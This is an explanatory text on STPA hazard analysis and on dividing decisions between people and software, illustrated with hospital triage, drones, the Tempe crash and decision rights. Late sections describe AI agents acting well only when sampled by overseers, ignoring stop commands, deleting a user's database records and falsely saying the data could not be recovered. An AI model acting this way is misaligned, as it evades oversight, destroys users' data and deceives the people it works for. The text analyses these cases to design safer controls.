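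Responsibility and authority would be mismatched if the hospital adopted the rule, considered earlier, that a senior clinician must approve every override. The nurse, who can see the patient, would still be responsible for correcting wrong ranks, but the clinician would have the final authority. The clinician may see only the receptionist's three entries, and could reasonably refuse an override on that information. Giving the clinician a better screen or returning the decision to the nurse might help, but choosing who should make the decision needs a separate analysis.

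### Starting from coordination instead

Another MIT thesis, Johnson's *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, presents STPA-Coordination, which focuses on how decision-makers coordinate. In STPA-Teaming, coordination is one of the nine dynamics, and the analyst reaches it only after finding an unsafe combination of actions. Starting with coordination makes more sense if people already know their teams work badly together and want to find out why. But an analyst who wants to check every combination of actions still needs something like Kopeikin's tables.

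Pennington's 2024 thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach*, applied the method to a "Loyal Wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies alongside a crewed one. The analysis produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. This shows that the method can give designers plenty to work on, but the number of scenarios is a poor guide to how many would occur in practice. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues then presented the method for teams of people and autonomous systems in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, published online in October 2025 and in the 2026 volume of *Safety Science*.

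Researchers have also used the method with observations of real operators. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* examined a Norwegian military programme that certifies people to operate several drones at once. The researchers saw communication break down, people become unsure of their roles, and operators and drones act on different intentions. They used STPA-Coordination to express problems like these as unsafe control actions. Problems observed this way are more likely to be real than problems found only by analysing a design. But the study is weaker evidence that the method would have predicted them, because the researchers had already seen them happen.

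### When a driver and a car steer together

Steering is a matter of degree, unlike a nurse's choice of whether to change a rank, and a driver and a computer can steer at the same time. *A Hazard Analysis Approach for Automated Driving Shared Control* (Monkhouse and Ward, 2024) gives two examples. In haptic lane keeping, a motor applies force to the steering wheel while the driver holds it. In a steer-by-wire car, electronics replace the mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, and a computer can mix the driver's input with the automation's.

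When a driver and automation share both moment-to-moment steering and higher-level decisions, a control structure that places the driver above the automation as its supervisor describes the arrangement poorly. Monkhouse and Ward therefore offer a different model of vehicle control and an STPA-inspired method to help analysts think through what could go wrong.

Suppose a car's computer averages the steering inputs from the driver and the automation. The driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid a cyclist, the automation steers 10 degrees right to stay in the lane, and the car goes straight. A table that records only whether each controller steered would have the same entry if both had steered left. If the computer instead gave the driver's input 80% of the weight and the automation's 20%, the car would steer 6 degrees left, which might not be enough. The analyst therefore has to consider how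 much authority each controller has at each moment.

Sharing the steering also complicates an older part of car safety analysis. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) reports on a workshop that identified a need to rethink "controllability", roughly how well a driver can prevent harm when something goes wrong. This ability is harder to judge if the driver may first have to overcome the car's own steering. The 2024 model gives analysts a way to reason about such conflicts, but its usefulness depends on whether it helps them find more of the important ones and whether fixing those makes cars safer.

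Research on drivers suggests that the conflicts deserve attention. In a doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, Maggi studied steering assistance during handovers between car and driver. When the driver chose to take over, assistance could cause the car and driver to steer against each other, so Maggi advised against it. When the car started the handover, the driver was less engaged with the road, and assistance was extremely helpful. An analyst who listed only "assistance on" and "assistance off" would miss this difference, so the analyst also needs to record in the table who started the handover.

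## Tracing causes and turning them into requirements

A table of unsafe control actions shows which decisions would be dangerous, but not why a competent nurse or a tested program would make them. In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how things could go wrong. Leveson and Thomas ask why a controller would act unsafely and why a safe action would fail to take effect.

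Analysts can easily forget to ask why a safe action might fail, because the controller seems to have done the right thing. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in Moscow in a crosswind, and, much as at Warsaw, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not register a landing. The pilots expected the thrust reversers to deploy as usual, so they applied high engine power to stop sooner. The reversers had not deployed, so the engines pushed the aircraft forwards and it hit a highway embankment.

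### Four places to look

The analyst looks for causes in the controller, the feedback it receives, the control path that carries its commands, and the controlled process. The aircraft examples below come from Leveson and Thomas.

| Place | Aircraft wheel brakes | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The crew see a fault light but leave the brake computer on, because their procedures don't tell them to switch it off | The software treats indigestion as minor |
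| Feedback | A locked wheel has a speed of zero, although the aircraft is still sliding | Nobody has recorded that the patient is grey and sweating |
| Control path | A wiring error stops the brake command from arriving | The software raises the patient's rank, but the nurse's screen does not update |
| Controlled process | The brakes work, but the wheels slide on a wet runway | The nurse calls the patient first, but he has gone outside |

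One fault can affect several of these places at once. In a 2013 aircraft incident, a battery malfunctioned and gave off smoke. The malfunction also cut power to the valves in the smoke-removal system, so the command to open them had no effect.

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure" or "delay". Such a list hides how factors combine, and the analysis becomes little more than an FMEA. A scenario also has to trace causes far enough back. For example, the scenario "The brake computer believes that the aircraft is still in the air" is unfinished, because an engineer can't prevent the false belief without knowing whether it came from a skidding wheel, a slow signal or a crosswind landing.

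Thomas has since developed a more systematic procedure, in which the analyst writes exactly four broad scenarios for each unsafe action and then fills in the details. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, illustrates it with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) failing to audit a manufacturer whose medical devices perform below standard:

1. Performance reports show the problem, but the FDA does not order an audit.
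2. The reports do not show the problem, so the FDA does not order an audit.
3. The FDA orders an audit, but nobody carries it out.
4. The audit takes place, but the manufacturer goes on producing unsafe devices.

Each version needs a different remedy. Better reports would help in the second case but would make no difference in the other three.

### Why a person would choose the unsafe action

Harrington describes a 2017 case at a Tennessee hospital in which a nurse meant to give a claustrophobic patient Versed before a scan but gave vecuronium instead, and the patient died. The unit was badly understaffed, and the nurse was covering several parts of the hospital and had less radiology experience than a specialist. The nurse had years of training and the drug cabinet had been through a hazard analysis, but nobody had looked as closely at the conditions in which the nurse had to use the cabinet.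 Prosecutors charged the nurse, while the managers responsible for those conditions did not face the same scrutiny.

Researchers at MIT have extended STPA to examine such conditions in advance. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) looks at why unsafe behaviour can seem appropriate at the time, taking as its example the pilots of Air France 447, which stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) added to the analysis the influence of organisations on the person at the controls. Harrington extended France's work from operators to the managers and regulators above them.

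These extensions lead the analyst to ask how the person chose the action, what they believed, and how they came to believe it. Suppose the triage nurse leaves the grey, sweating man with a low rank:

- **How she chose:** she works down the list from the top, because management judges her on how quickly she sees the patients ranked urgent.
- **What she believed:** she thought that a low rank meant the software had taken his appearance into account.
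- **How she came to believe it:** the software had been right about the last 50 patients with indigestion, and her screen doesn't show what information it used.

Saying "the nurse trusted the software too much" would cover all of this, but the hospital wouldn't know from that what to change. The detailed answers point to how management measures her work and how her screen is designed.

Harrington provides templates to help engineers with little training in human factors find such explanations. Some concern authority. A hospital manager may know that a ward needs more nurses but have no power to hire them. Others concern shared responsibility, as when everyone in an IT department knows a system needs an update but assumes a colleague will install it. Still others cover people who test a guess by trying something. A nurse whose equipment goes dark might switch on a light in another room to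 see whether the power is out. That test is harmless, but a person who tries an unfamiliar control to see what it does may be unable to undo the result.

Harrington demonstrated the templates on one system, US regulation of home diagnostic tests. The templates are more useful than a box labelled "human error", but some appear word for word under two of the four broad scenarios, so an analyst who works through them all will repeat some work.

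### Prompts for systems that contain AI

Barrett and colleagues developed a similar set of prompts for AI. In their model, people are the controllers and the AI is part of the process they control. The prompts would therefore help to analyse how the senior clinician supervises the ranking software, but not how the software itself ranks patients. They link characteristics of AI to each part of the control loop:

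- **Controller:** people may depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or be too slow to respond to it. They may also relax the rules after a period without accidents that was only luck.
- **Process model:** people may misjudge what the AI can do, or fail to notice that conditions have changed since its training. They may also be wrong about its goal, if their tests could not tell the intended goal from a similar one.
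- **Feedback:** the AI may behave well only when it expects a check.
- **Control path:** the AI may interfere with the way it verifies commands and treat a genuine controller as an imposter.
- **Controlled process:** the AI may ignore an instruction that conflicts with another of its goals.

The test case for the prompts is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor suspects' chats for bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified threat. Human overseers can add or remove terms for the agent to flag, update the agent, or order extra screening. They check samples of flagged and unflagged chats and compare the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources.

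In one scenario, the agent discovers patterns that predict bomb plots better than the overseers' list of terms. The overseers see unflagged chats that contain listed terms, conclude that the agent is malfunctioning, and order it to go back to the list. The agent then misses more plots. In another scenario, the agent can predict which chats the overseers will sample and follows instructions only in those. The samples look good while the agent misses plots elsewhere. Samples can therefore mislead the overseers in either direction about how well the agent detects plots, so the comparison with other sources is important. An analyst could also require the agency to choose samples that the agent cannot predict.

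Barrett and colleagues found the prompts straightforward to apply, but they were testing their own method on a case they had invented. They did not compare analysts with and without the prompts, and they call the list preliminary. Several prompts are also written for an AI that has its own goals and understands its situation. For simpler software such as the triage program, the prompts about dependence and changed conditions are more relevant.

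### Finding scenarios by experiment

When a neural network is the controller, the analyst often can't work out why it took an action. RL-STPA, which Senczyszyn and colleagues applied to the delivery drone described earlier, mostly relies on tests instead of explaining those actions. It leaves the first step of STPA unchanged, but the second step uses the phases of the flight in place of a control structure. Although the drone learns the whole mission at once, the analyst tests each phase separately and looks for patterns in the unsafe flights. The results lead to limits on where the drone may fly or to changes in its training, and then the cycle repeats.

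The researchers reported results only for obstacle avoidance. Without wind, the drone got past a single tree in all 20 flights. Its success rate fell to 95% in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the success rate was 90%. The researchers attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres of the wrong strength.

They concluded that the drone was safe to use in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. This is hard to accept because, even when passing a single tree in still air, the drone came within 0.25 metres of it, which their own analysis lists as a hazard. They counted those flights as successes because the drone did not crash. Twenty flights is also a small test, since a drone that failed one flight in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing all 20.

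In response, they added training stages with increasing wind and penalised the drone for flying too close to obstacles. The paper does not report the results of this retraining, so it does not show that the cycle makes the drone safer. The tests also show that wind and failure are correlated, but do not explain why. Training in wind might fix the underlying weakness or only the drone's response to wind.

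### The death in Tempe

The Tempe accident shows how causes at several levels of a control structure combine. According to the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a modified Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's driving software hit Elaine Herzberg at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across the road. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

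Bus & Motorcoach News quotes the NTSB's finding that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in that time. The software tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

A newsletter article, *Blind Spot*, explains what happened in between. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each change reset its tracking, so it did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to swerve around what it took to be a stationary object. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. Uber's developers had disabled the software's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually. It alerted the driver about 0.2 seconds before impact.

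Volvo's own automatic braking was off too. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber said it was incompatible with the self-driving system. The driver was looking down towards her phone. According to Fortune (2019), less than five months earlier Uber had reduced the drivers in each test car from two to one, and the unit running the tests had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

| Controller | Unsafe action | Why |
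|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Did not brake or steer away in time | It lost track of her movement whenever it reclassified her |
| Developers | Disabled emergency braking | It behaved erratically, and they relied on the driver to intervene |
| Test driver | Did not take over in time | She was looking down, and the alert came too late |
| Managers | Left one driver to supervise alone | They had no formal safety plan against which to check the change |

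Disabling the emergency braking was easier to defend if an attentive driver was always ready to take over, as was removing the second driver if the software could handle most emergencies. Together, these decisions left one person as the last safeguard, with nobody beside her to notice that she had looked away. People tend to watch automation less closely when they rarely have to intervene.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This claim covers only the first row of the table. If the new software misclassified something else, people's safety would still depend on the other three rows. The NTSB also looked beyond the company and asked NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to impose requirements on anyone testing such systems, as NHTSA (2020) recorded in its reply.

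### From scenarios to requirements

A requirement should prevent a particular scenario and be specific enough to test. In one unsafe action from the triage example, the software gives a low rank to an urgent patient [H-1]. The details below are invented.

One cause is **missing information**. The receptionist can see that the man with indigestion is grey and sweating, but the form has no field for how he looks, so the software ranks him low.

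The software learned from rankings made by past nurses, who often underestimated heart attacks that felt like indigestion. It repeats their mistake even when its information is complete and correct.

The man's blood pressure falls, and the software ranks him as urgent. But the network connection has dropped, so the nurse's screen still shows him near the bottom, with no sign that the list is out of date. The software acts safely, but its action doesn't take effect, and the hazard is the same.

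| Scenario | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The software must not give a low rank until reception has recorded whether the patient looks grey, sweaty or breathless. A "yes" must alert the nurse within 10 seconds | Enter records with "yes", "no" and no answer, then check the ranks and time the alerts |
| A wrong lesson | The software must miss fewer than 5% of urgent patients, overall and in each patient group on an agreed list | Run it on past patients whose final diagnoses are known |
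| An old screen | If the list is more than 30 seconds old, the screen must hide it and sound an alarm | Disconnect the network and time the alarm |

Where nobody has yet chosen a number, Leveson and Thomas write "TBD" (to be determined), which at least keeps the gap visible.

The requirement for the wrong lesson tests the software against final diagnoses, because a test against the past nurses' rankings would reward it for copying their errors. The smallest convincing test is roughly 59 urgent patients without a miss, since software that missed exactly 5% of urgent patients would still have about a 5% chance of getting 59 in a row right. The department sees 12 urgent patients a day, so it could collect 59 records in five days, but 59 records from a group that makes up 2% of urgent patients would take about eight months.

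New requirements can also create new hazards. If reception forgets to record how a patient looks, the software can't give him a low rank, and he may get no rank. An urgent patient could then wait past the time limit, which is H-2. The analyst therefore has to repeat the third step for each new requirement.

### Which remedy to prefer

Safety engineers conventionally try to remove a hazard first. If they can't, they try to make it less likely, then to control it when it arises, and finally to limit the damage.

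| Preference | Emergency department | Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Assess every patient on arrival, so that there is no queue | Test on a closed track without pedestrians |
| Reduce it | Record how the patient looks | Keep an object's movement history when its classification changes |
| Control it | Have the nurse recheck patients just below the urgent threshold | Brake automatically in an emergency |
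| Limit the damage | Keep resuscitation equipment in the waiting room | Brake hard even when it is too late to avoid a collision |

The order makes sense because the later remedies depend on more things going right at the last moment. Keeping pedestrians off the track prevents a car from hitting them however badly its software works, while emergency braking works only if the software detects the emergency in time.

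Removing a hazard can be expensive, though, and real roads would eventually have to replace the closed track. In the emergency department, assessing ten patients an hour takes up all of one nurse's time, so a queue is inevitable. A standard queueing model gives an average wait of about two minutes with two nurses who only assess patients. A second nurse would nearly remove the hazard, and the hospital should compare the cost of that nurse with the cost of the software and all its safeguards.

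Limiting the damage can still be worthwhile. In Tempe, the car was travelling at 40 miles per hour 1.2 seconds before impact. If it had braked hard after a further 0.3 seconds, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, it would have hit Herzberg at about 22 miles per hour. This is a rough estimate, and she might still have died, but her chances would have been better.

### Why "train the staff" is usually weak

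Training is a tempting remedy because it costs little and requires no design changes. Leveson and Thomas observe that when engineers find a design flaw late, they often expect operators to detect and fix the problem by following procedures.

Suppose the hospital's only new requirement is to train nurses on the limits of the ranking software. A one-hour course would meet it, and an inspector could check the attendance list, but neither would show that an urgent patient will move up the queue on a busy night. Training also does little about the three scenarios, because it can't add a field to the reception form, correct what the software learned or refresh an old screen. Likewise, training pilots to press the flight simulator's pedals more gently would not have given them the missing feedback.

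The effects of training also fade, and staff leave or cover for colleagues in unfamiliar departments. The Tennessee nurse's years of training did not prevent the wrong drug from reaching the patient.

Training is more useful when a scenario depends on missing knowledge, such as the nurse's mistaken belief that the software considers how patients look. Even then, showing her the three entries beside each rank would probably work better, because she would see the reminder on every shift. If the hospital still wants training, it should specify what the nurse must be able to do afterwards. For example, in a simulated shift with 40 patients, she must find the two urgent patients the software has ranked low and move them up within the time limit. If most nurses fail, the hospital should review the screen and the workload before it books another course.

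## Deciding which decisions go to people and which to software

The remedies so far rely on the triage nurse to correct the software's mistakes. A hospital could instead have her assess every patient herself, or let the software decide some cases without her. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this choice "function allocation" and have debated how to make it for more than 70 years.

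### Fitts's list

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that included 11 statements about what people and machines each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast or forceful responses, routine repetition, storing information briefly, calculation, and doing many things at once. A designer who followed the list literally would automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people.

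Comparing what people and machines do well is a sensible first filter, because there is little point in automating a task that the machine does worse. De Winter and Dodou argue that Fitts's list still describes how designers divide work in aircraft, robots and cars. But they defend it as a theory that explains choices designers have already made, rather than as a guide for making new ones. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that the attempt to make a list had been "trivial and somewhat misleading".

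The 1951 list gives no clear answer for triage. Ranking 240 patients a day is repetitive, which favours the software, but each rank takes judgement, which favours the nurse. Some entries are also out of date. In 1951 no machine could reason from cases to general rules, but the software in the triage example learned from past rankings.

The rest of the 1951 report was more cautious than its list. It warned against assuming that people could monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines broke down. It also predicted that pilots who relied on an autopilot would lose some of their skill at flying by hand.

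### Levels of automation

Fitts's list allows only two choices for each task, a person or a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer that decides, acts and ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the person approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time.

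The difference between those two levels becomes clear when the triage nurse is too busy to respond. The patient then has no rank at level 5, but at level 6 he has the rank the software chose. Designers using the scale have to decide which of these outcomes they want.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, apply levels of automation separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The triage software could collect measurements and calculate scores automatically while the nurse still decided every rank. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge each arrangement first by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to stop checking the automation, and loss of skills, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions.

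A level of automation describes what the machine does, which can be a poor guide to what the person does. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, point out that people may constantly override a highly automated system. A system at a low level, which only gives advice, may in effect command someone who has no time to question it. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to another researcher, agree that models based on such levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

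### What automation leaves for people to do

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that this leaves operators with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be an arbitrary collection, including the hardest tasks, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting them.

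Her examples come mainly from industrial plants. Operators who only monitor a process get less practice at controlling it, so even those who were once skilled may be clumsy when a fault forces them to take over, which is when controlling the plant takes more skill than usual. They also lack a current picture of the plant's state. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone taking over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

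If a company installs a computer because the computer makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can't reliably check those decisions for errors. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

In the emergency department, the senior clinician can suspend the software's ranking on the assumption that the nurses can manage without it. After two years with the software, some nurses may never have ranked a full waiting room themselves. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. The nurses might rank patients without the software for the first hour of a quiet shift. Their skills would probably fade less than a plant operator's, because they still examine patients. Bainbridge's analysis is more useful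 for predicting what will go wrong after automation than for choosing which decisions to automate.

### The objection to substitution

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, reject dividing tasks by whether people or machines are better at them. MABA-MABA lists ("men are better at, machines are better at") rest on the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argue that automation transforms the work, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. They would rather ask how people and automation can work well together.

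Once software ranks the patients, the triage nurse's job changes from assessing patients to finding the few the software has ranked wrongly. This is a different skill, and comparing her accuracy with the software's would not measure it.

de Winter and Dodou reply that theories about cooperation don't tell an engineer whether to automate a particular function, and are hard to test. This is a fair complaint, since somebody still has to decide whether the software may rank patients. Dekker and Woods are right about what the comparison leaves out, but a designer can't avoid the choice by refusing to compare.

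#### Designing around interdependence

Another approach is to study how tasks depend on one another before dividing them. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, apply this to electric aircraft that take off vertically. They want designers to allocate tasks so that people keep or improve their ability to handle situations nobody planned for.

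People's ability to respond without a set procedure matters in aviation. In research on major incidents where pilots prevented a possible catastrophe, equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of the incidents, and in over 45% of those cases the pilots had no checklist or procedure for the malfunction. Because the research covered only incidents that ended well, it shows that pilots can handle such malfunctions but not how often they succeed.

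Suppose the hospital buys wristbands that measure every patient's pulse. They would save the nurse a little time, but she would no longer have to touch the patient and look at him, which is how she might have noticed that he was cold and sweating. A list of separate tasks would show only the time saved. The hospital could still buy the wristbands, but it would need to give her another reason to touch and look at each patient.

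The weakness of this approach is that, according to Neogi and colleagues, research can't yet fully predict the effects of changing people's roles, especially in unforeseen conditions.

### Five requirements for any allocation

Feigh and Pritchett do not look for an ideal allocation. They set out five requirements that any allocation should meet:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it has.
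2. Each can perform all of its functions together, in realistic conditions.
3. The team can manage the extra work of coordinating.
4. The allocation suits the way the work unfolds over time.
5. The allocation is a deliberate decision, made early in the design.

Many designs meet the first requirement but fail the second. Automation often lowers a person's average workload but creates sudden peaks. For example, when an air traffic controller changes a flight's route, the pilots may have to reprogram a highly automated aircraft while also talking to the controller and finding new charts.

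The fourth requirement covers tasks that look separate but affect each other. If a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch while the automation controls its engine power, each can disturb what the other is doing, because pitch and speed are linked.

These requirements can rule out a bad allocation, but they don't produce a good one or provide a way to choose between two that pass. A companion paper, *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, offers measures for eight common problems, including workload, automation that interrupts people, and mismatches between responsibility and authority. Some of these problems show up only in a simulation or in real use.

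### A procedure for assigning decision rights

The following procedure combines these ideas with the control structure from STPA. It starts with two questions from the review *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*: is complete automation mandatory, for example for safety, and is it achievable? If the answer to either is no, the designer has to divide the work. Bainbridge gives a case for automation when a fault develops within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. Triage is slower, and the software can't see the patients, so people and software have to share the work.

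The designer then takes each control action in the control structure and decides who holds five rights over it.

| Right | What the holder may do | If the holder does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Suggest a decision, which has no effect yet | The others decide without the suggestion |
| Take | Put the decision into effect | Nothing happens |
| Veto | Block the decision before it takes effect | The decision goes ahead |
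| Override | Replace a decision that is already in effect | The decision stands |
| Suspend | Stop a controller from making this kind of decision | The controller carries on |

The last column matters because busy people often do nothing. Organisations also tend to confuse a veto with approval. If the senior clinician must approve every override, the nurse can only propose one, and the clinician decides. If the clinician has a veto instead, the nurse's override goes ahead unless the clinician objects in time.

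In the emergency department, the rights might look like this:

| Decision | Propose | Take | Veto | Override | Suspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank a patient | Patient or receptionist, by asking for a second look | Software | Nobody | Nurse | Senior clinician |
| Lower a rank that the nurse has set | Software | Nurse | Nobody | Senior clinician | Nobody |
| Enter someone ahead of the line at reception | Patient or nurse | Receptionist | Nobody | Nurse | Senior clinician |
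| Install a software update | Vendor | Management | Senior clinician | Management, by restoring the old version | Regulator |

The second and third rows resolve an overlap and a gap in authority found in the analysis of combined actions. "Nobody" is a valid entry if the designer chose it. A veto over ranks would require a pause before each rank took effect, so most patients would wait longer for no benefit.

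Each right then has to pass four checks.

#### Information

Whoever holds the right to make a decision must be able to tell when to use it. Someone checking software should ideally know something the software does not. The triage nurse has that extra knowledge when she can see the patient, but a clinician who has only the software's three entries does not.

#### Time

The person or software making a decision needs to act before harm occurs, and the decision must still be right when it takes effect. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) analyses the arrangement mentioned earlier, in which an operator approves or rejects software's plans for a fleet of drones. Earlier research had suggested that one person could control only four or five drones directly but could supervise about 12.

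The analysis produced 130 causal scenarios, several of them about late approval. A plan might become urgent after the software sent it, without any alert to the operator. Or the operator might approve a plan in advance, and conditions might change before the drones carried it out. The second problem could easily arise in triage. If the nurse confirms a low rank at 2:00 and the patient gets worse at 2:30, her confirmation still stands unless the hospital has given it an expiry time.

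#### Workload

The designer adds up the time a person needs for all their work in the busiest realistic hour, including the checking. Giving someone a right that takes one minute to use may be reasonable on its own, but not if they already have 60 minutes of work in that hour.

#### Accountability

Someone has to be responsible for the result, and that person needs enough authority and information to influence it. Feigh and Pritchett note that designers often give a machine authority while a person remains responsible for the outcome. That person then has to monitor the machine, which may not be in any job description. This mismatch can be acceptable if the hospital provides time for the monitoring. If the nurse is responsible for all 240 ranks a day but has time to check only 60, the hospital is holding her responsible for 180 decisions that she neither made nor checked.

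If a decision right fails a check, the designer can give it to someone else or change the conditions, for instance by adding staff or improving a screen. The designer then repeats the third step of STPA for either change, as for any new requirement.

### Permission for an operation and permission for an outcome

People can give software more authority to make decisions than they intended. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, discusses a 2025 case reported by Fortune. An entrepreneur was using Replit's AI coding agent to build a prototype on top of a contacts database. He wrote the most important limits on the agent in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records of executives. It also created about 4,000 fake user records and falsely told him that the lost data was unrecoverable.

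Huang argues that such tools ask for permission at the wrong level. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool asks for permission to perform operations, such as running a command, but the harm comes from the combined outcome of many operations. A user could approve 47 commands, each reasonable, without approving the result.

This distinction is useful, but the Replit case fits it only partly. The entrepreneur had set limits, but only as instructions to the agent, and evidently nothing else enforced them. If the database had refused the agent's delete commands, the records would have survived. Such a refusal controls a single operation, so controls at that level can still be worth having.

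Permissions for individual operations are not enough when each operation is legitimate and only their combined effect is harmful. Suppose the triage software places each new patient according to score. A man with a moderate score moves down one place whenever someone more urgent arrives. Each change is correct, but after 15 of them he has waited three hours and his condition has worsened. The software was allowed to reorder the queue, but nobody authorized it to keep him waiting indefinitely. The hospital could limit the outcome by requiring the nurse to see any patient who has waited an hour without a fresh assessment, whatever the patient's rank.

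Huang cites a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should delegate a task only if they can verify its outcome automatically. That would be too strict for triage, because the hospital may not know who was really urgent until hours later. It can verify waiting times automatically, though, so it can apply the proposal to that part of the outcome.

Another of Huang's cases concerns the right to suspend. A researcher at Meta asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval before acting. The agent lost that instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. She sent several stop commands from her phone, but it continued until she shut down the process. Her right to suspend the agent depended on the agent acting on her messages. The senior clinician's suspend button should therefore disconnect the ranking from the nurses' screens rather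 than send the software a request to stop.

### Three designs for the triage desk

The procedure can leave several acceptable designs, and the hospital then has to compare their results. The figures below are invented and replace the earlier ones for the software's accuracy and the nurse's speed. As before, ten patients arrive each hour and 12 a day are urgent. The software misses 10% of urgent patients, or 1.2 a day, by giving them a low rank. In all three designs the nurse may raise a rank but not lower it.

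**Design A** has the nurse and the software assess every patient separately. The nurse takes five minutes, doesn't see the software's score, and misses 10% of urgent patients. The patient gets the higher of the two ranks, but only after both have finished.

In **Design B**, she sees the software's score and either confirms or raises it. This takes one minute, and she catches 40% of the software's misses.

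**Design C** lets the software settle the 60% of patients it ranks low. The nurse spends five minutes on each of the others.

| | A: separate assessments | B: confirm the score | C: software settles low ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients missed per day | 0.12 to 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.2 |
| Nurse's work per hour, 10 arrivals | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Nurse's work per hour, 15 arrivals | 75 minutes | 15 minutes | 30 minutes |
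| Queue after four hours at 15 arrivals | 12 patients | None builds up | None builds up |

#### How independent the nurse is

The lower figure for design A applies if the nurse's mistakes are independent of the software's. She would then miss 10% of the 1.2 patients a day whom the software misses, or 0.12 a day, about one every eight days.

That assumption is optimistic, because the software learned from nurses' past rankings and may make some of the same mistakes. If she misses half of the patients the software misses, the total is 0.6 a day. Design A is then only 0.12 a day better than design B, and it uses 20 hours of nursing time a day instead of four. So before adopting separate assessments, the hospital should find out how often nurses and software miss the same patients, which can't be worked out from their separate accuracy figures.

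#### Wrong ranks and late ranks

In design A the nurse can assess 12 patients an hour. If 15 arrive each hour, the line grows by three an hour, and after four hours 12 people are waiting. Each assessment takes five minutes, so the next person to arrive waits an hour. When arrivals fall back to ten an hour, the line shrinks by only two an hour and takes another six hours to clear.

Suppose clinicians set a 30-minute time limit for ranking a patient. Waits in design A pass that limit two hours into the busy period and stay above it until three hours after the period ends. About 60 people arrive during those five hours. With 5% of them urgent, about three urgent patients per busy evening are still unranked when the time limit passes (H-2). Over the whole seven hours, design B would misrank about 0.3 urgent patients and design C about 0.45 (H-1).

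The design with the most accurate ranks is therefore the worst of the three on a busy evening, unless a late rank does far less harm than a wrong one. It is the best on a quiet day, although patients would still wait about 12 minutes on average for the nurse to start if they arrived at random.

The hospital could improve this by letting the software's urgent ranks take effect immediately while the nurse works through everyone else. Then only the patients the software missed, about 0.3 of the three late patients, would depend on her reaching them in time. But she might look less carefully, knowing that the software had already judged everyone in her line not urgent. The hospital could also use design A on quiet days and design B on busy ones, but someone would need the authority to decide when to switch.

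Letting the higher rank stand also increases the number of false urgent ranks. Suppose the nurse and the software each wrongly give an urgent rank to 5% of the 228 non-urgent patients a day. The software alone would produce about 11 false urgent ranks. If the nurse's errors were independent of the software's, the two together would produce about 22, nearly twice the number of truly urgent patients. The wrongly ranked patients would compete with the urgent ones for treatment bays, so some correctly ranked urgent patients would wait longer.

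### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

The result for design B is based on the nurse catching 40% of the software's misses. Design B would match the pessimistic version of design A if the nurse caught 50%, and the optimistic version if the nurse caught 90%.

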